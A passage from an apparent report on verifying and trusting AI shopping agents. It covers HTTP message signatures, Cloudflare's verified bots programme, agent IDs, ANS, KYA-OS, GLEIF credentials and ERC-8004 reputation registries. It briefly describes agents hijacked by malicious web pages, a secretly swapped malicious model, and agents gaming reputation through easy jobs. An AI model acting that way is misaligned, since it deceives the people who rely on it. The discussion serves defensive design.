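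The seller does not need an account with the operator or advance notice. Step 3 is risky, however, because a stranger has chosen the address that the seller's server will visit. An attacker could name an address inside the seller's network or serve an enormous file, so Meunier and Major recommend blocking internal addresses and limiting the size and time of each download. A small shop does not have to program this itself, because a company that already handles its traffic, such as Cloudflare, can check the signatures for it.

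The check can also be inconclusive. If the operator's directory is offline and the seller has no copy of the key, the request is unverified. Meunier and Major distinguish this from a signature that fails the check. They also warn against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, since an unsigned request may come from a person, a harmless program or an attacker.

### Why the address identifies the agent

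Operators should replace their keys from time to time, and the fingerprint in keyid changes with the key. A seller that identified an agent only by this fingerprint would treat it as a new agent after every change.

The draft therefore treats the address, or URL, as the identifier. To replace a key, the operator adds the new key to its directory before using it and removes the old one once it expires. The URL stays the same, so the seller can keep using its existing record.

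If somebody steals a key, the draft gives the operator no way to notify sites. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but a site that has stored a copy of the directory will keep accepting the key until that copy expires. The draft's example directory lets sites keep a copy for a day, so a thief could impersonate the agent for most of that day.

A seller can't identify an agent by its URL alone, because anyone can type that URL into a header. The seller also has to check that the key comes from that URL. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at his own URL and visits the seller, who stores the key. He then sends a second request that gives the URL of Ana's agent but is signed with his own key. A careless seller would look up only the fingerprint, find the stored key, see that the signature is valid and blame Ana's agent for whatever the fraudster did next. The agent's operator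 could not stop this by changing its keys, because the seller never looks at the operator's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up the URL and the key as a pair.

The address usually identifies an operator or one of its products. Thousands of running copies of the shopping agent may sign under the same address, so the seller would not learn that copy 7f3 opened the listing. The draft also discourages keys that belong to a particular person, because sites could use them to track that person.

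### Replaying a signature

The signature in the example covers the seller's domain name but not the page, the type of request or the contents of any form. Someone who copied the three headers at 7:02, perhaps from a log file, could attach them to different requests to the same seller until 8:02. They could send thousands of searches or submit an order form, and the seller would see a valid signature from Ana's agent every time. The thief could not spend her money without a payment token, but could easily get the agent blocked.

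The copied headers would not work at any other shop, because the signature covers this seller's name. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which still leaves an attacker plenty of time. An agent can reduce the risk by also signing the request type and the page address. The attacker could then reload the listing for camera 1182 but could not submit an order with the same signature.

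To protect the contents of an order form, the agent has to add a hash of them and sign that too. The draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no contents to protect. A site can also ask for a single-use number, a defence the eBay engineers also added to payment mandates. I think a seller should require both the hash and the number for orders. For browsing, a short expiry time is probably enough.

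### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at the URL signed the covered parts of the message, but the sender may be replaying a copy. According to Meunier and Major's draft, the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorized the request.

A fraudster can therefore pass the check by registering a domain, publishing a key and signing his requests correctly. If the seller blocks his URL, he can abandon it and set up another, which is the whitewashing problem again. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, and say the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

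Recognition is still useful to the seller. If forty earlier orders from this URL were paid without dispute, the seller has some reason to accept the next one without extra checks, and an impostor cannot use that record without a key or a replayable signature. The seller learns almost nothing from a URL it has never seen before.

An additional signature does not prove permission either. Ana's agent may use a browser that a second company runs in a data centre, and both the agent and the browser company can sign the request. The seller can then tell that the browser company forwarded something with the agent's signature on it, but not whether the agent, let alone Ana, allowed the company to act on their behalf. The draft leaves delegation to other standards, such as those built on OAuth.

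Operators could also publish more about themselves. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file with the agent's name, contact details, purpose and expected rate of requests, and a field for whether a user or the agent itself starts its visits. A seller with a complaint could then have an email address to write to. But nearly every field is optional, and because the operator writes the file, a fraudster can make one as convincing as an honest operator's.

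### Cloudflare's approval programme

A signature does not show whether an agent behaves well. Cloudflare judges that for the sites that use it. In 2025, Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduced a category called signed agents. To qualify, an agent had to act mainly for end users, run on a platform that signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare checked the signatures. Since July 2026, Cloudflare has included these agents in its older Verified bots programme, which also covers search crawlers and monitoring services.

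Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. The bot can identify itself with a Web Bot Auth signature, with a published list of IP addresses and a stable User-Agent string, or through a lookup that connects its IP address to its domain. To avoid abusing its access, it must not attack sites or evade their owners' preferences, and it must keep its request rate reasonable and obey robots.txt, a file in which site owners list pages that bots should avoid.

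Operators apply through Cloudflare's dashboard, where they also declare how their bots use content, as Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) explains. Cloudflare can later withdraw approval, and it removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of Verified bots after concluding that the company's crawling was incompatible with site owners' preferences. In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) announced continuous checks on whether these bots obey robots.txt and respect a site's "too many requests" replies.

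This gives the camera seller evidence about conduct that a signature can't provide. But the evidence is about web etiquette, and an agent that reads robots.txt and keeps its request rate low could still place orders with stolen cards. The seller also has to trust Cloudflare's judgement, and some engineers fear that companies in this position will become gatekeepers. Browserbase, which runs browsers for agents, compares a signed identity to a passport, because its usefulness to an operator depends on how many parties accept it.

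Approving an agent as a whole also makes it hard to deal with individual users. If one customer of the shopping agent commits fraud, the seller may block the agent's URL and lose Ana as a customer too. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) says that sites see the intermediary and not the people behind it. One response is a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). The seller could then refuse the fraudster and keep serving Ana. But if every shop received the same value for Ana, the shops could use it to link her purchases.

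### Visa's additions for purchases

In October 2025, Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. The protocol builds on the same kind of signed request and limits recognition to agents that Visa has approved. It also lets an agent tell a shop that it wants to look at or buy a particular product, provide details that help the shop recognise an existing customer, and pass on payment data in a form the shop accepts.

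The customer details would be of little use in Ana's case, because this seller has never dealt with her. Visa's approval and the payment data are more useful, because they would show that a payment company had vetted the agent and that there was a real account behind the order. Anyone can register a web address in minutes, but a bank normally checks people before it gives them a card. The seller would still need proof that Ana agreed to buy this camera at this price, which is what AP2's mandates are for.

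The payment companies are now trying to make their approvals work across networks. In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and Ant International launched a Know-Your-Agent framework. *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes it as common standards for identifying and verifying agents that make purchases. Each network would keep its own risk controls, so an agent that one accepts could still fail another's checks.

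Visa is also preparing merchants and payment providers for purchases made by agents. It opened its Agentic Ready programme to them in November, according to Cyprus Mail's *Visa expands Agentic Ready to help scale trusted AI commerce across Europe* (2026). Birch (2026) notes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Visa announced live agent transactions on its network in July.

### The working group is behind schedule

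The IETF approved the Web Bot Auth group's charter on 23 October 2025 and gave the group about six months to send its main specifications to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which reviews standards before publication. Web Bot Auth missed that deadline.

| Planned work | Due at the IESG | Position in early September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A method for authenticating bots and agents | April 2026 | First working-group draft, not yet with the IESG |
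| A way to give sites more information about them | April 2026 | A proposal by individual engineers |
| Advice on running the system | August 2026 | No document attached to the milestone |

The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September, four months after it was due to send a finished specification to the IESG. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) lists this as version 00, and no later version had been found by early December. Adoption means the group has agreed to work from this text but can still change any part of it.

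Part of the delay dates from the group's meeting in November 2025, twelve days after it was chartered. Several participants wanted to know what problem the proposals were meant to solve, and the chairs dropped the planned technical sessions to discuss that, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). One of the chairs, David Schinazi, conceded that "perhaps we jumped the gun". In December 2025 the IETF still listed only five drafts by individuals and none from the group.

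The debate was still unresolved in the summer. The IETF (2026) agenda for the July meeting gave forty minutes each to the signature draft and a rival approach. The rival, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), proposes to let sites separate wanted from unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender.

Companies deployed signatures before the standard was finished, and the draft has changed since. Meunier and Major changed the identifier from the key to the URL in one of the revisions that led to the September draft. They had already changed the format of the Signature-Agent header, but some deployed agents still send the old format, so the draft allows sites to accept both.

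## Tying each agent to a person or company that answers for it

A fraudster who signs his web requests correctly can still abandon his address after a complaint and set up another, because nothing connects the address to him. Some AI governance researchers want to close this gap by having each agent carry an identifier. The identifier would lead a seller to information about the agent and, if something goes wrong, to someone who can explain the purchase, stop the agent or refund the money.

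*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for giving AI systems identifiers by comparing them with other things that have them. People can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its maintenance and incident history, and manufacturers can use serial numbers to recall faulty products.

### An identifier for each instance

An ID in this proposal consists of an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string for one instance of an AI system, which Chan and colleagues treat as roughly one user's session with it. The string could have one part for the system and another for the instance, as in `shopping-agent:7f3`. The attributes are any information that might help a counterparty. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest starting with a description of the system, a record of its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started this instance or that it started.

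They identify instances because two copies of one product can behave differently. A malicious web page may have hijacked Ana's copy but not her neighbour's.

To rely on an ID, the seller has to know that nobody altered it in transit, that its stated author wrote it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing encryption and signature methods can handle all three. The seller also has to trust the author, an issue Chan and colleagues leave aside.

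*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds identity binding, in which somebody checks the identity of a person or company and then links it to an agent or its actions. The name doesn't have to be public. An intermediary could hold Ana's name and release it only when somebody needs it for legal action, much as internet providers give customer details to criminal investigators. Or a credential could show only that some real person is responsible for the agent, and either arrangement would suit the camera seller.

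### What the IDs would be used for

Suppose Ana's agent malfunctions and floods the camera seller and a dozen other shops with faulty requests. Each shop can block the agent, but that won't stop it elsewhere. If it presents the same ID everywhere, the shops' complaints to its operator will all identify the same instance, which the operator can shut down without affecting other customers. This works only if the operator responds to complaints, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

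Chan and colleagues also describe a user who sets up an agent to run telephone scams. The agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies, and each makes calls through a telephone service that records the sub-agent's ID. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could often trace the calls through IP addresses anyway, so the IDs might only save time. A careful scammer could also run the agents on his own computer and give them no IDs.

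IDs could also carry certificates. Ana's agent might seek assurance, before hiring the price checker, that nobody has planted malicious instructions in the checker's recent inputs. An auditor could examine the checker's history and attach a certificate to its ID, but the auditor would see everything in that history. The 2025 paper also suggests certifying which tools an agent can use and whether it deletes sensitive data afterwards. If counterparties prefer certified agents, companies have a reason to build agents that qualify.

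### Who would make agents carry them

The operator bears much of the burden of an ID, while the seller gets much of the benefit. Chan and colleagues therefore expect the pressure to adopt IDs to come from services, large companies and governments. A service could limit how fast agents without IDs may send requests, or offer a more reliable interface to agents that have them. Website encryption became normal in a similar way, without any central authority enforcing it, partly because browsers warned people about unencrypted sites.

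According to the 2025 paper, online platforms will probably matter most, because many of them lose money to fake identities. One person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. But an ID is of little use until other parties recognise it, so a single camera seller that demanded one today would mostly turn away customers.

Governments could break this deadlock by requiring certain highly consequential services to obtain an ID from any AI system that uses them, as Chan and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper. A bank might have to ask for one before a large transfer. They reason that governments already require identity checks for some financial transactions to prevent fraud, and that IDs would help investigators when an agent takes part in a scam. They see a similar case for services that let agents contact people, since an agent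 that can persuade people to act for it can do much more harm.

This is narrower than registering every agent. Chan and colleagues doubt that a universal requirement would be justified, given the burden on users and operators and the uncertain effects on society, and they want agents without IDs to keep some access to services. Selling a used camera for 280 euros is hardly a large transaction, so the narrower rule would probably not help the seller.

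*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for registering agents under web domains, asserts that regulators are moving towards mandatory agent identity, but its evidence is weak. It cites Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. As Chan and colleagues point out, a person can know that without knowing which system it is. The paper also cites a US request for public comments, which imposes no obligations. Neither example requires anyone to register agents, and they don't settle whether any government had required this by late 2026.

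### Decentralized identifiers and credentials

Several of the technical schemes use decentralized identifiers (DIDs). A DID points to a file containing its owner's public keys, so the owner can prove control of the DID with a signature. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) argues that identifiers from a central registrar suit agents badly, because agents are copied and retired at machine speed on platforms that do not trust one another.

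*Identity, Delegation & Proofs*, documentation from Vouched, a company that sells identity checks, describes two common kinds of decentralized identifier (DID). A `did:key` is derived from a public key, so any program can create one instantly, but changing the key creates a new identity. A `did:web` is tied to a domain and, like the address in a signed web request, stays the same when the key changes.

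The seller can't tell from a DID alone who to complain to. That information has to come from a verifiable credential, which involves an issuer, a holder and a verifier. For instance, a company that has checked Ana's passport could issue a signed statement of her name. Her agent would hold the statement, and the seller would verify the signature.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) starts from domain names, which most companies already have. Narajala, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Name Service (ANS)*, proposed the original version, and Courtney and colleagues' draft of April 2026 simplifies it. To register the shopping agent, its operator would go through these steps:

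1. The operator sends a registration authority the agent's domain, its version number, an address where other programs can reach it, and a request for a certificate.
2. The authority checks that the operator controls the domain, for example by asking it to publish a particular value there.
3. The authority obtains a certificate that connects the agent's key to a name such as `ans://v4.2.0.shopping-agent.example`. A separate, ordinary web certificate covers the domain.
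4. The authority records the registration in a transparency log. Entries in this public log are linked by hashes, so anyone who compares two states of the log can detect a deleted or altered entry.
5. The operator adds records to its domain that point to the log entry.

The seller could then ask Ana's agent for its certificate and look up the registration. Ana's agent could also verify the price checker, more thoroughly when more money is at stake. It might check only the web certificate, also compare that certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's records, or do both and consult the log as well.

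Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with the example of a payment agent that is about to wire 50,000 dollars to a supplier, while an impostor has registered a look-alike domain and obtained a valid web certificate for it. Basic ANS registration would not stop this impostor, because the impostor does control the look-alike domain. In the original proposal, the registration authority validated the legal entity behind an agent. In the new draft, proof of the organisation's identity is optional and only improves the agent's score with services that rate agents.

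The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard, and said it would let people verify an agent's permissions and whether its code remains unchanged. The April draft offers less. It leaves a user's permission to be handled by separate tokens and lists checks on running software as future work. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the project's home page, also claims less than the announcement, and says that applications still decide what an agent may do. The specifications are still drafts, though GoDaddy's *Discover Verified* already offers a registry based on them.

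### Know-your-agent credentials

Banks have to "know their customers", and several companies now sell "know your agent" checks modelled on that requirement. KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is an open framework for such checks. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026), Vouched donated it to the foundation in March 2026, and a task force of several organisations is developing it.

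Keisner and Hobbs, in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, explain that an agent must present its own DID, a credential that identifies its user, and a credential from the user that sets out what the agent may do. They compare this to a power of attorney, which a property company can accept from a lawyer it has never met. The agent also signs a fresh proof for each request, as with a key-bound access token. Each proof works only once and typically expires after five minutes.

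Of the schemes here, this would tell the seller most about Ana, including a name it may not need.

Vouched's product falls short of the framework in two ways, according to its documentation. KYA-OS forbids a provider to hold an agent's private key, but Vouched holds the keys of the agents it hosts. The product also checks only the last permission in a chain. If the price checker claimed that Ana's agent had passed it a permission, a service using the product would not check that claim.

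### Legal-entity identifiers

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) starts by identifying the company. It manages the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code for organisations that regulators in more than 100 jurisdictions already use in reporting. A newer version, the verifiable LEI, puts the code into signed credentials.

GLEIF's working paper *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes extending these credentials to agents. One credential would identify the company, and a second would identify an officer, such as its finance director. The officer would then issue the agent an Agent Mandate Credential, stating what the agent may do, up to what amount, with whom and until when. A payment provider could use these credentials to trace the agent to a named officer of a registered company.

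According to the working paper, probably no one can soon give agents a fixed identity of their own, because they consist of models, tools and sub-agents that keep changing. The paper suggests that, in the meantime, it may be enough to establish who controls an agent and what that party has allowed it to do. Chan and colleagues have a different starting point, since they want to tell one instance from another.

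Kech (2026), GLEIF's chief executive, argues in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* for putting the company's identity in place now. Kech's main example is a prototype that lets a customer on a call or in a chat check that an agent belongs to the company it claims to represent. Ana is not a company, so GLEIF's scheme could help with her purchase only by identifying the business that runs her agent.

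| Scheme | What the camera seller would learn | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| ID proposed by Chan and colleagues | Which instance is buying, and its system's record | Ana's name, unless someone has bound it to the ID |
| ANS | Which domain and software version the agent is registered under | The legal company, Ana and her permission |
| KYA-OS | The agent's identifier, Ana's identity and what she allowed | The company that runs the agent |
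| GLEIF's proposal | The company, the officer who authorised the agent and its limits | Ana and her consent |

### Who vouches for the issuer

All these schemes require the seller to trust somebody it may never have dealt with. GLEIF offers the clearest basis for that trust. Identity Week's *ISO standardises GLEIF's digital organisational identity* reports that anyone can trace a verifiable LEI back to GLEIF, and that a committee of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions oversees the system. But this chain only establishes the company's identity. In its working paper, GLEIF prefers that the company issue the credentials describing its own agents. The seller would know who had made a claim about the shopping agent, but would have no independent evidence that the claim was true.

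ANS lets any organisation run a registration authority, so the seller has to choose which ones to accept. A shared list of approved authorities is planned. One company may also run both the authority and the log that records its decisions. Courtney and colleagues warn that an attacker who took over that company could forge registrations with no independent check. They propose periodically copying a fingerprint of the log to a public ledger that the company does not control. This would make it hard to rewrite old entries but would not show that a new entry was genuine.

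Certificates of good conduct have a poor precedent in TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, as Chan and colleagues recount in the 2025 paper. A study they cite found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. They call this adverse selection, because the site owners with the most to hide were the keenest to get a certificate. The same could happen with agents if a certificate is cheap and sellers treat it as a reason to take less care. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose how they check.

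### Agents that last seconds or change their model

Ana's agent might start a sub-agent that searches one website and stops four seconds later. Under Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal, the company running the agent can immediately give the sub-agent an ID and link it to its parent. But the company can't always see such links, because a user can paste the contents of one session into another, or combine agents from two companies into a system that neither company knows about. People who run agents on their own machines would need a separate way to get IDs, which the paper leaves for future work.

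Registering every sub-agent with ANS would be impractical. Courtney and colleagues aim for a typical registration to take less than two minutes, but this sub-agent would have ended well before then. They also want an authority to handle 1,000 registrations an hour. The 1,000 agents in McGuinness's example, each creating five sub-agents a day, would use about a fifth of that capacity. ANS avoids the problem by registering software versions, so all copies of version 4.2.0 share one name. The seller therefore couldn't use the ANS name to report copy 7f3 specifically.

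When an agent's model changes, its behaviour changes but its identity stays the same. Chan and colleagues would give the system a new identifier whenever its model changes, and ANS requires a new version number and certificate for every change to the software. Both rules depend on the operator reporting the change. Chan and colleagues note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card.

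An operator could also conceal a change deliberately. Ramil and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a valid DID, builds a good reputation and then secretly swaps in a malicious model. They propose recording a fingerprint of the approved model and comparing the agent's behaviour with it over time. That could help a marketplace that sees thousands of purchases, but it is less useful to the camera seller, who sees only one. According to GLEIF's working paper, showing that an agent is running the approved configuration at the moment it acts is an open problem, and Kech says methods for identifying models are not yet in production.

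### Cancelling a credential

If Ana's agent goes wrong, somebody has to cancel its credentials, and the seller has to find out in time. ANS is designed to make a cancelled certificate visible within five minutes, but an agent can place many orders in that time. Cancelling the certificate for version 4.2.0 would also affect every customer who uses that version.

It is also unclear who would cancel the registration of an agent that cheats. In Courtney and colleagues' design, independent monitors report problems, and the authority acts only when several monitors agree and it has confirmed the evidence itself. But the monitors compare an agent's public records with the log, so they would have nothing to report about an agent that sells boxes of bricks as cameras from a domain whose records are in order.

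KYA-OS publishes cancelled permissions in a signed status list, which services can check without contacting the person who gave the permission. Under the framework, cancelling a permission must also cancel everything that depends on it. If Ana withdrew her agent's permission, the price checker should lose any permission the agent had passed to it. Vouched's documentation warns customers not to rely on this rule, because its product does not yet check chains of permissions.

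GLEIF's working paper estimates that a service can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has recent copies of the keys and cancellation records, but needs several seconds if it fetches everything afresh. For 28 million consumer purchases a day, the paper's rough figure for the United States, checking against stored copies would need less than one server, while fetching everything afresh would need thousands. Shops would therefore have to rely on stored copies, like the local lists that Reece proposes. The paper leaves open how old those copies may be and who pays for what an agent buys before a cancellation shows up in them.

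## Public registries where anyone can register and rate agents

A legal-entity code, a payment network's approval and a place on Cloudflare's list each come from an organisation that can refuse or revoke them. Some blockchain developers want agents to have an identity and a track record that nobody can withhold.

Supporters of public registries object that platforms own reputations today. A camera seller with 2,000 good reviews on one marketplace can't take them to another, and loses them if the marketplace closes the account. Singh (2026) argues in *What is ERC-8004?* that this arrangement fails for agents, which work across companies and countries that have no common operator. In a public registry, a two-person company could register its agent without anyone's approval and show every customer the same record.

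A record of conduct can also help Ana judge whether the company running the seller's agent ships what it sells, which she can't learn from the company's name alone. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither web certificates nor decentralized identifiers record conduct. Ana can hardly judge the seller from her own experience, since she may buy one used camera in ten years. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) argues more generally that no single agent can establish which services are reliable, so agents need to pool their observations.

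### The three registries of ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering and rating agents on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single one can rewrite old entries. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft in August, and the system went live on 29 January 2026. By September, more than twenty networks had it, according to Singh.

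Each registry is a small program on the blockchain. The identity registry gives an agent a number and an owner. The number is a token like those people use to trade digital art, so the owner can sell it. The reputation registry holds ratings. The validation registry is meant to record checks of specific pieces of work, but the official release doesn't include it. Singh reports that the designers withdrew it to rework it with specialists in secure hardware.

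| Registry | On the blockchain | Usually stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's number, its owner and a link to its registration file | The file, which lists the agent's name, description and contact addresses |
| Reputation | The reviewer's address, a number, up to two tags, and a link to any details | The details, such as the task and a proof of payment |
| Validation (planned) | Who checked the work, and a result from 0 to 100 | The work itself and the evidence |

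Storing large files off the blockchain saves on fees. The blockchain can hold a hash of the file with a review's details, but the details are lost if somebody deletes that file.

*ERC-8004* doesn't define what counts as an agent. One participant in the public discussion of the standard complained that it is really a registry of service addresses, some of which may lead to agents. A registered number could therefore refer to the shopping agent as a product, to copy 7f3 or to an ordinary price database, and anyone reading its ratings has to find out which.

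### Looking up the seller's agent

Suppose the camera seller has an agent that takes orders, registered as number 4205 on a network called Base. The purchase could go roughly as Singh describes, with an optional check of the seller's website added:

1. Ana's agent asks the identity registry who owns number 4205 and where its registration file is.
2. It fetches the file and finds the address for orders. It can also look for a matching file on the seller's website, which would show that whoever controls the site recognises this agent.
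3. It asks the reputation registry for a summary of the ratings, and supplies a list of the reviewers it wants to count.
4. If the result is good enough, it agrees a price with the seller's agent and pays.
5. When the camera arrives, it posts a rating and attaches the payment receipt.

The main fields of the rating might look like this:

```json
{
  "agentId": 4205,
  "value": 87,
  "valueDecimals": 0,
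  "tag1": "starred",
  "feedbackURI": "https://reviews.example/4205-ana.json"
}
```

The tag "starred" marks a quality rating out of 100, according to SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*. Another reviewer could use the same number field for a response time of 560 milliseconds, so a program that averages the two without checking the tags gets a meaningless result. Ana's agent can withdraw its rating later, but the entry remains, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a reply, so the seller could show that it gave a refund.

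Publishing all this reduces privacy, because anyone who connects the agent's blockchain address to Ana can see which sellers she has rated. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes cryptographic proofs that would let an agent show that its score is above some threshold without revealing the record, and let reviewers submit ratings that nobody can link to their addresses.

The reputation registry rejects ratings from an agent's owner and from any address the owner has authorised to manage it. The owner can easily get around this rule by creating another address for free and rating the agent from there. Earlier drafts also required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance, which would have let a dishonest owner authorise fake customers and refuse real ones. Participants in the discussion objected that the requirement held back feedback without stopping fake reviewers,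 and the launched version does not include it.

### Who turns the ratings into a score

A pre-launch draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* warns that Sybil attacks can inflate the reputation of fake agents. It describes the standard's contribution as making ratings public in a common format, with scoring systems expected to come from others. The registry summarises an agent's ratings only if the person asking names the reviewers to count.

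There are good reasons not to give agents an official score. In an early discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant warned that a single score would encourage monopoly. Another described trust as "a vector from Alice to Bob" that also depends on the topic. For example, someone might value a photographer's opinion of a camera shop but not of a hotel.

Chard's Cairn, a separate platform where agents rate the services they use, shows what a scoring system can add. It uses a Beta model, which in its basic form estimates the chance that the next deal will go well from *g* good reports and *b* bad ones:

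(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

Cairn gives a seller with three good reports and no bad ones a score of 0.8, and a seller with 300 good reports 0.997, so a short record counts for less than a long one. It also gives ratings less weight as they age, so those from before a change of model gradually lose influence.

Ana's agent has never dealt with any of the reviewers, and none of this helps it decide which ones to believe. It could use a rating company's list, but then it would be relying on a central judge again. Unlike with Cloudflare's list, though, a rival company can compute another score from the same public ratings, and Ana's agent can switch to that company.

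Singh recommends counting only ratings that come with a payment receipt. The designers decided against making receipts compulsory because some services are free and others bill outside the blockchain. A receipt shows that money moved, but it doesn't prove a real sale, because a seller can pay itself from a second account and lose little more than the fee. Xiong and colleagues found that ratings in the live registry rarely came with proof of a real transaction.

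An agent's record stays on the network where reviewers posted it, so it is less portable than advocates of public registries suggest. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes running one agent on three networks, with a separate identity and reputation on each. A record can also move when it shouldn't. If the seller sells number 4205, the ratings go with it, so Ana's agent should check when the number last changed hands.

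### Signed credentials and authority that grows

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind, sets out a framework for agents that hire other agents. It defines reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a private threshold that each customer sets for each kind of task. The paper doesn't test the framework.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can build a good public record by accepting only easy, low-risk jobs. They propose a portfolio of signed credentials about particular skills to address this. After each job, the customer would sign a statement recording the agent, the task it completed, the date and the specification it met. Forty such statements about cameras under 300 euros would be relevant to Ana, but would show very little about the seller's ability to sell a 20,000-euro film camera.

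Fake customers can sign statements too. The paper's example of a useful credential is one from a reputable AI consortium, but this relies on an issuer, which the blockchain developers wanted to avoid. There could at least be many issuers for Ana's agent to choose from.

The paper also proposes letting an agent's authority grow with its record. A new agent might face a cap on the value of each transaction and need a person's approval, while one with a long record could work with little supervision. This limits what a fraudster can gain by completing forty cheap sales honestly and cheating on the next. If an agent's score suddenly drops, an automatic circuit breaker would cancel its access tokens, including any it had passed to other agents.

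Tomašev and colleagues list reputation sabotage as a threat, in which false complaints drive a competitor out of the market. A rival with enough fake customers could trigger the circuit breaker and stop an honest seller from trading for a day. The paper suggests damping sudden changes in reputation to keep markets stable. That would protect the honest seller, but it would also give a real thief more time before being cut off.

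### Deposits

A deposit gives even an agent with no track record a reason to behave well. In the scheme that Tomašev and colleagues describe, the seller's agent would put money in escrow, held by a program on a blockchain. The program treats the job as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching deposit. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who loses money.

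How large the deposit should be depends on how often the panel catches fraud. Suppose the program also holds Ana's 280 euros until the dispute period ends. A seller who ships a box of bricks keeps the 280 euros if he gets away with it and loses his deposit *D* if he is caught. If the chance of being caught is *p*, fraud loses money on average when

p × D > (1 − p) × 280

A deposit above 70 euros is enough if the panel catches 80% of frauds, but it has to exceed 840 euros if the panel catches only 25%. In that case, Ana herself would have to deposit more than 840 euros to complain about a 280-euro camera, and many honest customers would give up. The panel also can't check what was in the box, and may have only Ana's photograph of some bricks and the seller's photograph of a camera.

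Deposits make fake identities expensive. One proposal in the ERC-8004 discussion would scale the deposit with the value of the jobs an agent may accept, so that ten thousand fake agents would need ten thousand deposits. This would also favour companies with money to lock up, so the registry would lose some of the openness that made it attractive. AgentBond, which its developers described later in the discussion, has deposits, escrow and two-out-of-three votes by reviewers, but it runs on a test network.

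### Running the work again

Some work is easier to judge objectively. To check the price checker's answer, Ana's agent can ask a validator to rerun the job on the same data and compare the results. The validator puts down its own deposit, which it loses if it reports dishonestly.

Repeating a long computation in full takes a lot of computing power, so AgentChain, another project on a test network, repeats only the disputed part. The two sides compare their intermediate results to find the section where they first disagree, then divide that section and compare again until they reach a single step, which the blockchain can check itself. The developers say eleven rounds are enough to find one disputed step among four billion.

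Checking an agent's work by running the task again depends on an honest second run giving exactly the same result. One critic in the discussion argued that an agent given the same task on two machines will almost never produce identical results. If one run values a camera at 270 euros and another at 262, somebody has to decide whether the first was wrong or just different. A second run also repeats any error in the data. If the recent sale prices were fake, both runs will give a bad estimate, and the validator will approve it.

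The validator may also have ties to the price checker. ERC-8294, a draft extension from June 2026, would let whoever requests a check specify how many validators must take part and how many independent operators they must come from, as 林 (2026) reports in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*. The operator requirement works only as well as the method for telling whether two operators are independent.

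### Proving which program ran

The price checker could instead prove what it ran by using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement about the code running inside it. Ana's agent could check that statement before sending any private data, though it would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. This would help show that an agent is running its approved configuration when it acts, a problem GLEIF left open.

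Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML) removes the need to trust the hardware. The price checker would produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular output, and could keep its data secret. Singh says this method offers the highest level of assurance and is currently the most expensive. A participant in the ERC-8004 discussion said it already works for smaller models.

Both methods can show that the price checker ran the promised program, but not that the program is any good or that it doesn't favour sellers who pay its operator a commission. They also can't show whether the seller shipped the right camera, because they only check software.

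Verification also takes time and money, which Tomašev and colleagues call a reliability premium. If the price check costs Ana fifty cents, she is unlikely to pay two euros to have the result verified. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury good, leaving poorer users to rely on unchecked agents, and they want checks to be compulsory for some tasks, including financial transactions.

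## The case against requiring agents to identify themselves

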